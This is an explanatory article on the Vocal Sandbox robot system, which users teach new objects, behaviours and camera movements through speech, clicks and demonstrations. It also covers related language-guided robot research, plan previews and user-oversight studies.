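# Vocal Sandbox and Siddharth Karamcheti's work on teaching robots through language

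## Background: robots that take instructions in words

Vocal Sandbox is a robot system that a person can teach while working beside it, by speaking, by clicking on a camera image and by moving the robot's arm. Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2024) introduce it in *Vocal Sandbox* with the example of an animator shooting a stop-motion film with LEGO figures. The animator rearranges the set between frames while a robot arm carries the camera. When the animator asks for "a tracking shot around the Hulk", the system has no command for tracking, so its language model cannot turn the request into a plan. The robot says so aloud and waits. The animator then guides the arm through the shot once, which roboticists call a kinesthetic demonstration. From this the system builds a new command, `track`, which takes a location as its argument. When the animator later asks the robot to push in on Loki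 and then track around the tower, the system produces the plan `zoom_in(Loki); track(Tower)`, draws the intended camera path on a screen and moves once the animator confirms.

Jennifer Grannen and Siddharth Karamcheti led the Vocal Sandbox project as PhD students at Stanford University. Karamcheti had graduated from Brown University in 2018 with a degree in computer science and literary arts. Stanford ILIAD's *People*, the member list of Dorsa Sadigh's robotics lab, dates his PhD from 2019 to 2025 and lists Percy Liang as his second adviser. He then joined the Toyota Research Institute as a research scientist. His Georgia Tech faculty page, *Siddharth Karamcheti*, lists his most recent industry job as autonomy research lead at Walden Robotics. The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs* describes the company as a Toyota spin-out that builds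 wheeled humanoid robots for factories. Georgia Tech introduced him as a new assistant professor in August 2026, in *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together*. Sadigh and Liang co-wrote Vocal Sandbox and the three earlier systems it grew out of, so the ideas belong to a small group.

### Planner, API and skills

Vocal Sandbox has one part that handles language and another that handles movement. The language part, called the language model planner, is an ordinary language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 2024 experiments) that turns a spoken request into a short program. The program may use only the functions and named objects on a list that the system supplies, called the API (application programming interface). Programmers use this term for the set of commands through which one piece of software can operate another.

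Grannen and colleagues write the API at moment *t* as Λ*ₜ* = (*Fₜ*, *Cₜ*), where *F* is the set of functions and *C* the set of things that can fill their brackets, such as objects and places. The subscript matters because the list grows as the user teaches. Each function has four parts:

- a name, such as `goto`;
- a type signature, which states what kind of argument the function accepts (for `goto`, an object);
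- a one-line description in plain English;
- a body, which states what the function does.

The planner receives this list together with the new request *uₜ* and the history *hₜ* of earlier requests and plans, and generates the plan *pₜ* from all three:

*pₜ* = LM(· | *uₜ*, Λ*ₜ*, *hₜ*)

A valid plan for "place the candy in the gift bag" is `pickup(CANDY); goto(GIFT_BAG); release()`. Here `pickup` is a high-level behaviour, a named function built from other functions. It goes to an object and then closes the gripper. Users can build further behaviours from it. Before the arm moves, the system expands high-level behaviours as far as necessary and replaces every name with a usable value. `CANDY` becomes a description of a gummy, sandwich-shaped candy that a vision model can look for, and `HOME` becomes a set of coordinates.

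Low-level skills carry out the plan. A skill is the routine behind one function call, and it turns the robot's current observations and the values from the plan into a sequence of arm movements. Some skills in Vocal Sandbox are hand-written, such as closing the gripper. The skills for handling objects rely on a keypoint, a single pixel that marks where the named object lies in the camera image. The system uses that pixel to work out the object's outline and then its position in space. For camera moves, the system uses dynamic movement primitives, or DMPs. A DMP is an equation fitted to one demonstrated movement. The system can use it to replay that movement towards a new goal or at a new speed, so a demonstration around the Hulk can be reused for the tower.

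Separating a planner from a set of skills was common before Vocal Sandbox, but most such systems gave the planner a fixed library of skills. The language model lets such a planner handle new wording and new combinations of familiar steps well, but it cannot supply a movement for which no skill exists. Grannen and colleagues give the example of "hold this still". A robot arm can easily do this, and a language model can easily interpret the request. However, if the library contains only functions for going somewhere, grasping and releasing, the planner has no suitable function to call, even if the user rephrases the request.

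The command "pack the candy" exposes a different gap. The robot can make all the movements, but its API has no entry that links the word "pack" to a sequence of them. For "grab the green toy car", the API has the function and lacks only the object. Vocal Sandbox lets the user fill each gap while working with the robot, by explaining the steps, clicking on the object or demonstrating the movement.

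Restricting a language model to listed functions can also make the system fail openly before the arm moves when a function is missing, as happened with the Hulk. But the model may instead choose a listed function that does not fit the request.

### Three earlier systems

The group had worked on the first of these gaps, the undefined word, four years earlier. *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang, 2020) describes a system that let users define a new command using commands it already had. The robot was simulated, in a simplified household with objects but no physical space, and it started with six actions: go to, pick up, open, close, switch on or off, and put. A user who typed "wash the coffee mug" was told that the system did not understand. The user then did the job step by step in simpler commands, and afterwards marked which sequence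 of actions had washed the mug. The system stored the new command with the object left blank, as "wash the ⟨object⟩", so that "wash the tomato" would work at once.

The program checked for a match by measuring how close a new sentence was to the ones it had stored. If the distance exceeded a set threshold, it returned "not sure" and did nothing. The researchers had first tried a standard neural translation model, which had no such threshold and translated "wash the coffee mug" into the command to open the mug.

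Twenty paid crowdworkers each did five tasks of one type with the system. The main measure was the number of sentences a user needed divided by the number of basic actions in the task, so a value well below 1 would mean that teaching had been worthwhile. After five tasks the average was only slightly below 1, and most people had gone back to basic commands. The ratio fell to about 0.2 in the one case the paper highlights, which was picking up an object, cooling it and putting it away. That task needs at least twelve basic commands, so an abbreviation saves more, but the figure comes from only three users.

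Karamcheti and colleagues offer two explanations for the low reuse. Simple tasks may not be worth the effort of teaching. They also blame a lack of transparency. Users could not easily tell what the system had learned from their teaching, and after it misunderstood one command, they kept to safe ones. Their worry was reasonable, because a system that had learned "wash the spoon" would respond to "wash the table" by trying to put the table in the sink. Vocal Sandbox keeps this way of teaching and adds a screen that displays the plan.

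The next two systems moved real robot arms. *LILA* (Language-Informed Latent Actions), by Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), addresses a problem in assistive robotics. A person with limited mobility may be able to operate a two-axis joystick, but the arm on the wheelchair has seven joints. Users usually have to switch between modes, each controlling two directions of the gripper's movement, which is slow and frustrating. LILA instead uses an instruction to set what the joystick controls. After "place the cereal bowl on the tray", one axis might control the gripper's distance from the bowl and the other its angle to the rim.

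The method learns this mapping from demonstrations. During training, one network compresses each demonstrated arm movement to two numbers, and a second network reconstructs the full movement from those two numbers, the robot's state and the instruction. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. After training, the joystick supplies the two numbers and only the second network is used. The instruction is necessary because the robot's state alone is ambiguous. For example, a gripper next to a milk jug could be about to pour it or push it aside.

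Ten university students tried LILA on a mock breakfast table while an experimenter typed their instructions. They got further with LILA than with mode switching. They also got further than a robot that worked alone by imitation, even though that robot had learned from twice as many demonstrations. Success still dropped steeply at the last step of a task, where pouring and placing require fine control.

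LILA replaced each instruction with the most similar sentence from its training data. This worked well for terse input such as "yellow in purple", which correctly became the instruction to put the yellow banana into the purple basket. But LILA had no equivalent of the 2020 system's "not sure" reply, so it also replaced requests for things outside the training data with requests for things inside it, without telling the user. The safeguard was that the user drove the arm with a joystick and could stop at any moment.

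When the arm strayed, many participants also called out corrections such as "a little to the right", which the system could not use. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, built a successor, LILAC, that could. Suppose a user is sliding a book into a shelf with a few millimetres to spare, and the book arrives at a slant. The user says "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick switches to controlling the gripper's tilt. Once the book is level, the user presses a button to cancel the correction and restore the joystick's earlier mapping.

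A correction such as "to the left" means the same thing wherever the objects are, while "towards the blue marker" depends on where the marker lies. LILAC used the language model GPT-3 to tell the two kinds apart, and ignored the scene for the first. One demonstration of "to the left" could then cover all situations, which kept the training data to 50 demonstrations of full tasks, plus corrections that took less than two hours to record.

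In a study with twelve students, LILAC did significantly better than LILA and a robot trained by imitation at grasping objects, moving them and finishing the task. The students preferred it on six of seven survey questions. Cui and colleagues report that some participants soon abandoned the original instruction and did most of the job in correction mode, one axis at a time. Part of the advantage may therefore come from finer manual control rather than language itself. LILAC interpreted every sentence in isolation, so it could not handle "undo that" or "no, the other way". It also could not tell whether "rotate" referred to the user's point of view or the robot's.

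With LILA and LILAC, the user steers the arm through the whole movement, so they can easily stop it but can't do anything else in the meantime. In Vocal Sandbox, the arm moves by itself once the user has approved the plan, and the user is free to do something else.

### The other design: one network for everything

Karamcheti has also worked on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which have neither a planner nor an API. A VLA is a single neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. He was one of three lead authors of *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024), an influential example. The team started with Prismatic, a model that answers questions about images, which came from an earlier Karamcheti paper, and trained it further on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations.

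OpenVLA encodes a robot arm's movements as entries in a language model's vocabulary. It describes each small movement by seven numbers, divides the usual range of each number into 256 steps, and assigns each step to one of the 256 least-used entries. The model then predicts the next movement as it would predict the next word. With 7 billion parameters, OpenVLA beat RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion, by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. The team released the weights, code and training data, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that many later projects built on the model.

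Teaching a VLA something new normally means training it on more demonstrations, because it has no list of functions that a user could add to. Kim and colleagues showed that this training can run on consumer graphics cards, which makes it cheaper.

VLAs have advanced quickly since then. Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes models that clean homes that were not in their training data and one, π0.7, that folded laundry on a type of robot for which it had no laundry-folding training. It also reports that OpenVLA and π0, another well-known model, both score above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark but fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions.

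## How a user teaches Vocal Sandbox a new object, behaviour or movement

When a user teaches Vocal Sandbox something new, the system adds an entry to its API, the list of functions and objects its planner works from. The planner uses the longer list, Λ*ₜ*₊₁, at the next request. A lesson can take effect within seconds because the system only extends this list and leaves its language model unchanged.

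In the prompts that Grannen and colleagues published for their gift-wrapping experiment, the list starts with five functions (`go_home`, `goto`, `grasp`, `release` and `pickup`) and two objects, the candy and the gift bag. Six example requests show the language model how to use them. One example maps "go away!" to `go_home`. The prompt also includes a warning that speech recognition makes mistakes, so "put the carrots in the back" probably means "in the bag".

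### Teaching a behaviour by explaining it

At this point the request "now can you pack the candy in the bag" has no valid plan, because no function has the name `pack`. The planner also cannot tell from an unknown verb how many arguments the function should take, or of what type. The system therefore picks out "pack" as the missing word and asks the user to explain it using things the robot can already do. The user says, "Pick up the candy; go above the bag; drop it," and the planner translates this like any other request:

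`pickup(CANDY); goto(GIFT_BAG); release()`

If the system simply stored this sequence under the name `pack`, the new command would only ever pack candy. Instead, it makes the language model fill in a form with three required fields: a name, a list of arguments and a one-line description. For this example, the model supplies the name `pack`, one argument `obj` that must be an object, and the description "Retrieve the object and place it in the gift bag." The system then replaces `CANDY` in the user's steps with the variable:

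`pack(obj) = pickup(obj); goto(GIFT_BAG); release()`

Computer scientists call this first-order abstraction. The group's 2020 system did the same when it stored "wash the ⟨object⟩". Vocal Sandbox adds the new function to the API immediately. Once the API also has an entry for the toy car, "pack the toy car" becomes `pack(TOY_CAR)`, which expands into the same three steps.

A single example does not determine which words should become variables. The user also mentioned the bag, so a function with two arguments, one for the object and one for the container, would fit the explanation equally well. Here the language model's output is a `pack` function that works only with the gift bag, so a user who later wants to fill a box must teach another function.

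The type check can also allow impossible plans. The published prompts give the candy and the bag the same type, so `pack(GIFT_BAG)`, an instruction to put the bag inside itself, passes the check. The user has to catch such a plan on the screen before the arm moves.

### Teaching an object with a click

When a user gives the command "grab the green toy car", the planner can match "grab" to `pickup`. That function accepts only objects, so the system infers that "green toy car" is an object and drafts a new entry, `TOY_CAR`. It shows the entry to the user, who clicks on the car in the camera image. The robot then carries out the command, and if it succeeds, the system keeps the entry.

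The prompt tells the language model to return a new name when an object is missing from the list, rather than fail, and to "respond as best you can" even when unsure. This spares the user many error messages, but it could also lead the system to treat a misheard word as a new object.

The arm needs an object's position as well as its name. A small neural network takes the camera image and a description of the object and scores every pixel from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring pixel, called the keypoint, is the network's estimate of the object's centre. FastSAM, an existing model that divides images into separate objects, then outlines the object containing that pixel. The camera above the table measures depth as well as colour, so the system can convert the pixels inside the outline into 3D points. Hand-written routines use those points to move the gripper.

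A click supplies the keypoint directly. Another existing model, XMem, follows the outline from one video frame to the next, and the system stores the outline under the object's name, so "the green toy car" keeps referring to the same car for the rest of the session. Grannen and colleagues do not describe retraining the network after a click. The system seems to learn which object on this table the name refers to, rather than what toy cars look like in general.

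The team labelled only 25 images to train the network, marking three keypoints in each. The network learned to predict a blurred spot centred on each labelled pixel. The team also trained it on cropped, sheared and rotated versions of the images.

To justify building their own network, Grannen and colleagues used images from their user study to compare it with two general models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and OWLv2. OWLv2 searches images for objects described in words. A prediction counted as precise if it fell within 14 pixels of the correct location, about the radius of the toy car. Vocal Sandbox was precise in 69.4% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 15.9% and OWLv2 in 1.8%. The average error was similar for all three, at 30 to 36 pixels, because the objects stood so close together that even a prediction on the wrong object was never far from the right one.

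The test may favour Vocal Sandbox. The locations it treated as correct were those that users had clicked on or confirmed during the study, so when a user had accepted the system's own prediction, that prediction became the label. A rival that marked a different part of the same object could then be scored as wrong. Vocal Sandbox's network had also trained on images made for this setting. Even with these advantages, it missed about three times in ten.

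General models have improved greatly since 2024. *ACE-Brain-0.6* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 2,591 questions about images from robot recordings. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 90.9% and Gemini 4 Argon 78.5%. These figures are not comparable with the 69.4%, because the questions also cover counting objects and matching them between two cameras, and a point counts as correct anywhere inside a box around the object. *GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new models on the same images. In crowded scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.6 out of 100 for pointing at the objects named, while GroundingDINO, a detector from the same period as Vocal Sandbox, scored 32.9. A team building the system today could probably do without the 75 labels.

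Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra often reports objects that are absent. If a user asks for an object the robot has never seen, a model with this tendency may send the gripper to the wrong object when it should prompt the user to click on the correct one.

Grannen and colleagues also chose keypoints because people can easily see a marked pixel on a screen and correct it. That reason still holds as vision models improve, and newer systems still use points this way. *Pointing-VLA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, predicts points and paths that people can inspect before the system uses them to move the robot. Adding this guidance to π0.5, a VLA related to π0, raised its success rate on a real robot from 52.7% to 80.7%.

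### Teaching a movement by guiding the arm

A camera move has a shape and a speed, which a click cannot convey. For the LEGO film, the user therefore guides the arm through the shot while its motors give way to the hand. The system then fits a DMP to the recording. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, set out the standard equation. For one coordinate *y* of the camera's position, it is:

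*τ*²*ÿ* = *α*(*β*(*g* − *y*) − *τẏ*) + *f*(*x*)

Here *ẏ* is the velocity, *ÿ* the acceleration and *g* the goal. Without the last term, the equation describes a spring with a brake. The spring pulls the camera towards the goal more strongly the further away it is, and the brake gets stronger as the camera moves faster. The constants *α* and *β* set the strength of the spring and the brake. Vocal Sandbox uses *α* = 25 and *β* = 25/4, a ratio that gives just enough braking to keep the camera from overshooting the goal. The constant *τ* sets how long the movement takes.

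The spring alone would pull the camera straight to the goal. The forcing term *f* adds the shape of the demonstration, such as the curve around the Hulk:

*f*(*x*) = [Σ*ᵢ* *ψᵢ*(*x*)*wᵢ* / Σ*ᵢ* *ψᵢ*(*x*)] · *x*(*g* − *y*₀), where *ψᵢ*(*x*) = exp(−*hᵢ*(*x* − *cᵢ*)²)

Each *ψᵢ* is a bump-shaped function that peaks at stage *cᵢ* of the movement, and *hᵢ* determines how narrow the bump is. The weight *wᵢ* determines how hard the forcing term pushes at that stage, and in which direction. Vocal Sandbox uses 32 bumps, so it learns 32 weights. The starting position is *y*₀.

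The variable *x*, called the phase, takes the place of a clock. It starts at 1 and decays towards 0:

*τẋ* = −*αₓx*

Because *f* contains the factor *x*, its pushes fade as the movement ends, and the spring brings the camera to rest at the goal. Grannen and colleagues print the phase equation with a second derivative, *τẍ* = −*αₓx*. This appears to be a misprint, because *x* would then oscillate indefinitely and the pushes would never fade. Ijspeert and colleagues, whose version the Vocal Sandbox team adopted, use the first derivative, as do Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues (2021) in their survey of the method, *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics*. Saveriano and colleagues also call the constants *hᵢ* widths, while Grannen and colleagues call them heights.

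One demonstration is enough to calculate the weights. Its first and last positions give *y*₀ and *g*, and its length gives *τ*. The recording also supplies the position, velocity and acceleration at every moment. Rearranging the main equation then shows how large the push must have been at each moment:

*f*_target = *τ*²*ÿ* − *α*(*β*(*g* − *y*) − *τẏ*)

The system chooses each weight so that *f* matches these values as closely as possible around the corresponding bump. This is a weighted least-squares problem with an exact solution. Writing *s* for *x*(*g* − *y*₀) and summing over all moments in the recording:

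*wᵢ* = Σ *ψᵢ* *s* *f*_target / Σ *ψᵢ* *s*²

The calculation involves no gradual training. For a movement in several dimensions, Ijspeert and colleagues give each coordinate its own equation and weights, but all the equations share the same *x*, which keeps the coordinates synchronized.

To reuse the movement, the system keeps the weights and changes *g* or *τ*. A new goal stretches or shrinks the path but keeps its basic shape, because the pushes scale with the distance *g* − *y*₀. Ijspeert and colleagues showed this with a handwritten letter "a". When they moved its end point far away, the DMP produced a larger "a", but the result looked more like a "u" when they removed the factor *g* − *y*₀.

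A larger *τ* makes the same movement slower. In Vocal Sandbox, the user can set the duration by asking for a number of frames or by choosing an adverb. The same skill produced 30 frames over 8 seconds for "pan around slowly" and 8 frames over 1.33 seconds for "pan around quickly".

Because of this scaling, the path becomes its mirror image if the new goal lies on the opposite side of the starting point. If the start and the goal coincide, *g* − *y*₀ is zero and the forcing term disappears, so the basic equation cannot reproduce a full circle, which ends where it began. Ijspeert and colleagues offer variants that can. The version in Vocal Sandbox also has no term for obstacles, so a path that was clear around the Hulk might hit something near the tower. However, the system can use a DMP to calculate the whole path in advance and draw it on the screen for the user to check.

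### The LEGO film

Grannen and colleagues tested teaching the robot movements by making a short film. One author directed it and needed both hands for the set, so a foot pedal replaced the buttons for speaking and cancelling. In two hours of continuous work, the director and robot shot 232 frames, or 52 seconds of film. The robot shot 99 frames (43%) with camera movements the director had taught it, while the set stayed still. It carried out 40 new commands, including "let's frame the tower in this shot" and "zoom into Iron Man".

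The taught movements worked from new starting points, towards new goals and at different speeds, as the equation predicts. But the director had helped to build the system and knew what it could do, so the film cannot show whether a newcomer could have done the same. It also cannot show whether teaching saved time, because the team did not compare the session with one using ordinary camera controls.

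### Skills that need more than one demonstration

A DMP works well for moving a camera through empty space, because only the path matters. Grannen and colleagues acknowledge that their system struggles with dexterous tasks such as helping someone bathe. A few clicks or a single demonstration gives the robot too little information about how to adjust a movement during contact.

In *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue*, Gu, Kondepudi and colleagues (2024) collect more data for each skill. Their sandwich-making robot compares the description of each step with the descriptions of the skills it already has. If no skill is similar enough, it asks the user for a demonstration, and the user steers the arm through the step with a handheld controller, as few as three times. The system then trains a small set of additional weights for the new skill and leaves the existing weights unchanged,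 so that it does not forget what it has already learned.

Sixteen people taught this robot to spread butter or pour pepper. When they returned at least a day later, it performed the new skill in all 16 trials and completed the whole sandwich in 13. A version that asked for human help with the unfamiliar step every time completed 14 sandwiches, but users could spend a larger share of the session writing emails when the robot had learned the skill.

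Gu and colleagues argue that their method has more potential to scale than keypoints and DMPs, but they did not test it against Vocal Sandbox. Their method needs over five hours of training between sessions, while a user of Vocal Sandbox can try a new camera move straight away and repeat the demonstration if it looks wrong.

Sometimes a user only wants to adjust a movement that the robot already knows. *MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this, built at the German Aerospace Center. A user can push the arm while it moves, say "move more to the left at the start", or drag a point along the path on a screen. MOMO turns each correction into a via-point, a position that the path must pass through. The user can therefore make a rough change by voice and refine it by hand. A Vocal Sandbox user can change the goal and speed of a DMP but must give a new demonstration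 to change its shape.

In an earlier test of MOMO's language component, the system interpreted 80–100% of commands as intended, depending on the type of change. Its most common mistake was adding a speed change the user had not requested. Voice adjustments took 15.4 seconds on average in the version shown at a 2025 trade fair, and a later software rewrite cut this to two or three seconds. Knauer and colleagues observed that visitors to the fair preferred touch for small corrections and speech for requests such as "avoid the red box", but they have not yet run a formal user study.

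MOMO's language model can only choose from tools that developers have written in advance. Each numerical setting has fixed limits, such as 5 to 30 newtons for contact force when finishing a surface, and the software rejects values outside them. These restrictions contain some of the model's mistakes, but they also prevent a user from adding a command like "pack" by explaining it.

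## How a user checks and corrects the robot

A Vocal Sandbox user can catch a mistake at several points between making a request and the arm finishing its movement. In the gift-wrapping experiment, participants had two physical buttons beside their non-dominant hand, one for talking and one for cancelling. The robot listened only when the user pressed the talk button, and sounds marked when it started and stopped listening. Grannen and colleagues preferred this to an always-on microphone because it reduced transcription errors and costs and let users tell what the system was doing.

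A monitor outside the robot's workspace then shows the transcript, so the user can immediately spot transcription errors. It also shows earlier requests, whether the system is in its normal or teaching mode, and a preview of the plan before the robot moves. For a task with objects, the preview shows the program, the keypoint and the outline of the target object. For a camera move, it shows a simulated arm with the user's original demonstration drawn in green and the new path in blue. The user can play the simulation at the speed of the real movement.

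The robot then asks aloud for approval, with a question such as "does this plan look ok to you?" The user has to say "OK" before the robot carries out any of the plan, according to Karamcheti in *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the project.

If the user presses the cancel button before the arm moves, the system discards the plan and goes back a step. During a movement, the button halts the arm and makes it compliant, so its joints give way when someone pushes them. The arm is normally stiff while it carries out a skill, but once it is compliant, the user can push it off an object or a trapped hand.

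The cancel button depends on the system's software. As a backup, the participant and the experimenter could both reach a hardware emergency stop, which cuts the robot's power and locks the arm mechanically.

The preview shows which object the robot will reach for, but not whether the candy will slip out of the gripper. Once the arm is moving, the user can stop it but can't adjust it with a remark like "a bit higher". That matters little for packing a bag, but it would matter a great deal for helping someone bathe, which Jennifer Grannen hopes the system will eventually do. A preview couldn't replace feedback during the movement, such as the "That's too much" she imagines a person saying as the robot scrubs.

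### Planning errors and perception errors

Suppose the user says "pack the candy" and the robot packs a ball. Someone who watches only the arm can't tell why. The planner may have written `pack(BALL)`, or it may have correctly written `pack(CANDY)` and the vision network then put the keypoint on the ball.

The preview shows the program and the keypoint separately, so the user can see which one is wrong. If it is the program, the user can cancel and rephrase the request. If it is the keypoint, rephrasing is unlikely to help, but the user can correct it by clicking on the candy. Without the preview, a user might reword a request several times even though the planner had produced the right program the first time.

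### The gift-bag study

Grannen and colleagues tested the system with eight non-experts, whose average age was 25. Each participant assembled four gift bags with each of three versions of the system, in random order:

- the full version;
- a version that could learn new behaviours from spoken explanations but could not learn low-level skills;
- a fixed version that could learn neither.

Every bag contained candy, Play-Doh, a toy car and a card, which the participant copied by hand from a 96-word script. Participants wrote the cards while the robot packed, so instructing or watching the robot took time away from writing. Participants first practised each version on a different task, throwing objects into a trash can. The sessions took 23 hours in total, or almost three hours per person.

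Compared with the simpler versions, the full version needed 22.1% less supervision time. Each spoken command triggered 19.7% more low-level skills, the team's measure of how complex the taught behaviours were. Individual skills failed 67.1% less often. The drop in failures was statistically significant against both simpler versions, and the gain in complexity was significant against the fixed version. Grannen and colleagues mention no significance test for the time saved.

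The large drop in failures probably comes from the clicks, which were how users taught low-level skills in this experiment. Users of the other two versions could not correct the vision network with clicks, so it could keep making the same mistake.

Participants also ranked the three versions on six qualities. The full version ranked significantly higher than the fixed one on four, including ease of use and helpfulness, but not on trust or predictability. Grannen and colleagues suggest that any robot acting on its own is somewhat less predictable, because its learned skills are imperfect. With only eight participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

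Two versions of the paper's abstract give different figures for the users' preference, so its size is uncertain. Neither version explains how the team turned rankings into percentages.

| Users' preference for the full version | Preprint, November 2024 | Conference proceedings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | +20.6% | +31.2% |
| Helpfulness | +10.8% | +13.0% |
| Overall performance | +13.9% | +18.2% |

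The proceedings abstract by Grannen and colleagues keeps the 22.1% figure for supervision but omits the figures for complexity and failures.

The study provides little evidence of how well the safeguards work. The team built all three versions on the same base system, including the screen, so the comparison measures the value of teaching, not of the preview. The published measures also don't include how often participants approved a wrong plan or how quickly they stopped a bad movement. Grannen and colleagues count reduced supervision as a benefit, reasoning that a more capable robot needs less of it. But a user who stopped paying attention would also spend less time supervising.

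### Putting the Play-Doh last

The best evidence that users understood the robot's weaknesses comes from how they handled the Play-Doh in the same study. While assembling their first two bags, many participants noticed that the vision network was especially bad at finding it, so they taught the robot a behaviour called `assemble_bag()` that packed the Play-Doh last. They could then write their cards during most of the packing and turn to the robot only for the step likely to fail.

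Grannen and colleagues credit the system's modular design, in which separate parts do distinct jobs. Participants could see that the planner was working and the vision network was at fault, so they kept using the planner and worked around the fault.

The workaround relied on a failure that always involved the same object and was frequent enough for people to notice within two bags. It also helped that the items could go into the bag in any order and that a mistake did no harm. A user could not plan around a rare failure in this way, or one that might happen at any step. Grannen and colleagues don't report how many participants used this strategy or how much time it saved them.

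### Would a single network do as well?

Grannen and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the planner and the skills separate. The first, that the general models of 2024 were poor at finding objects on a cluttered table, is no longer a strong reason. The second is meant to hold even if single-network models improve. They argue that users of a modular system can locate a fault and give feedback to the part that caused it. In a VLA, which has no such parts, a new object in the background may disturb the robot's movements in arbitrary ways. That first error can then put the robot in an unfamiliar situation and cause more errors, with no intermediate step for the user to inspect.

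The argument would be much weaker if users could simply tell a VLA what it was doing wrong. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with five VLAs. It distinguishes instructions about what to do, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from instructions about how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end".

For each failed attempt, another AI model watched the video and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers then reran the attempt from the same starting point. In one condition they added the correction. In another they added its opposite, for example by changing "left" to "right". In a third they added nothing and changed only the random seed, which gave the VLA another try.

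| Share of failed attempts that succeeded when rerun | Fresh try | Correction | Opposite of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs built to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The corrected reruns kept the original seed, so they didn't benefit from a fresh random try. Comparing the correction with its opposite avoids this problem, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the five models. A user who tells such a robot to move left can't count on it doing so. Bad corrections explain only part of this, because 44 of the 50 corrections the researchers checked by hand matched the actual failure.

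Park and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the problem. A typical recording has one instruction for the whole episode, so the model can use the words to identify the task and then ignore them. When the researchers trained the models on descriptions of each segment of the movement, the arm followed the direction of a correction in about 84% of cases, up from about 53% (chance would give 50%). However, success rates did not rise consistently. The models also failed a harder test, in which the researchers instructed them to approach a carrot from one side because an invisible barrier blocked the other. Every attempt that reached the goal went over the barrier.

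Descriptions of this kind are becoming cheap to produce. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) presents a tool that adds plans, steps and imagined user interruptions to existing robot recordings. Processing 100 half-minute episodes costs about $1.20 in computing. The way the tool divides episodes into steps still matches human annotations poorly.

Robots that do respond well to spoken corrections often have a separate language layer. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the user's speech and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which the vision-language-action model π0 then carries out. The vision-language model writes a new command every second, or immediately when the user speaks. If the robot picks up a bowl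 while clearing a table and the user says "that's not trash", the robot puts it back down.

Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average over 40% higher than GPT-4o's in the same role. π0 without the upper layer did not react to live feedback. A version of π0 trained on the same synthetic conversations as the upper layer also did worse than Hi Robot.

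The researchers themselves used the separation between the layers to locate faults. When a human expert typed the commands in place of the upper model, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly, so the researchers concluded that most failures came from choosing the wrong step, not from moving badly. Grannen and colleagues want ordinary users to be able to make this kind of diagnosis.

In *π0.7* (2026), which presents a later model from the same company, a person talks the robot through three kitchen jobs for which the model had no robot training data: loading an air fryer, emptying one and toasting a bagel. The person gives one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer", and the jobs take up to five minutes. This coaching worked much better with π0.7 than with the company's earlier models, which did very poorly.

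The team then used the recorded instructions to train an upper model that prompts π0.7 without a coach. On five tasks, it roughly matched live coaching. An explanation thus becomes a skill the robot can repeat, as it does when a user teaches Vocal Sandbox to "pack". But Vocal Sandbox stores the lesson as a line of code that the user can read, while π0.7's upper model stores it in network weights.

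*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model of the same name, describes a long search for the source of the model's knowledge of air fryers. The developers found two episodes of a robot closing one, plus some data from a public collection, and none of it looked much like what the robot did in the tests. A user has little chance of working out why a skill fails if the developers can't easily find out why it works.

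These newer systems support a narrower version of the argument for modularity. They show that a robot can accept spoken guidance without hand-written skills or a fixed list of functions. But Hi Robot and π0.7 both still pass readable instructions from an upper layer to a VLA, and a user could inspect those instructions much like a Vocal Sandbox plan. π0.7 can also work from a generated image of the scene after the next step, which a developer could show to the user as a preview. The VLA itself is harder to inspect. If the command is "pick up the bowl" and the arm goes to the wrong place, there is no marked pixel to show whether the VLA misidentified the bowl or identified it correctly and reached badly.

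### Karamcheti's case for keeping a person nearby

In the 2024 Stanford HAI article, Karamcheti called modularity "the key mechanism we have right now for trust and reliability". The gift-bag study can't confirm the claim about trust, because all three versions of the system were modular.

In an August 2026 interview with Georgia Tech, Karamcheti made an economic argument for deploying a robot at a 95% success rate and letting it improve by working with people. Raising the rate from 90% to 95%, he said, takes much less data than raising it from 95% to 99%, yet many companies are spending heavily to reach 99% so that their robots can work without oversight. If a person is always nearby, he said, he can design a system that "sequences tasks and anticipates human intervention". The participants who put the Play-Doh last were sequencing tasks this way themselves.

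The plan depends on the person noticing the other 5%. People tend to check a machine less carefully when it usually works, particularly while they are busy with something else, such as writing a card while a robot packs. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency. Participants in the gift-bag study had reason to stay alert because the vision network often missed its target. At a 95% success rate, a user would see 19 good plans for every bad one, and saying "OK" could become a habit.

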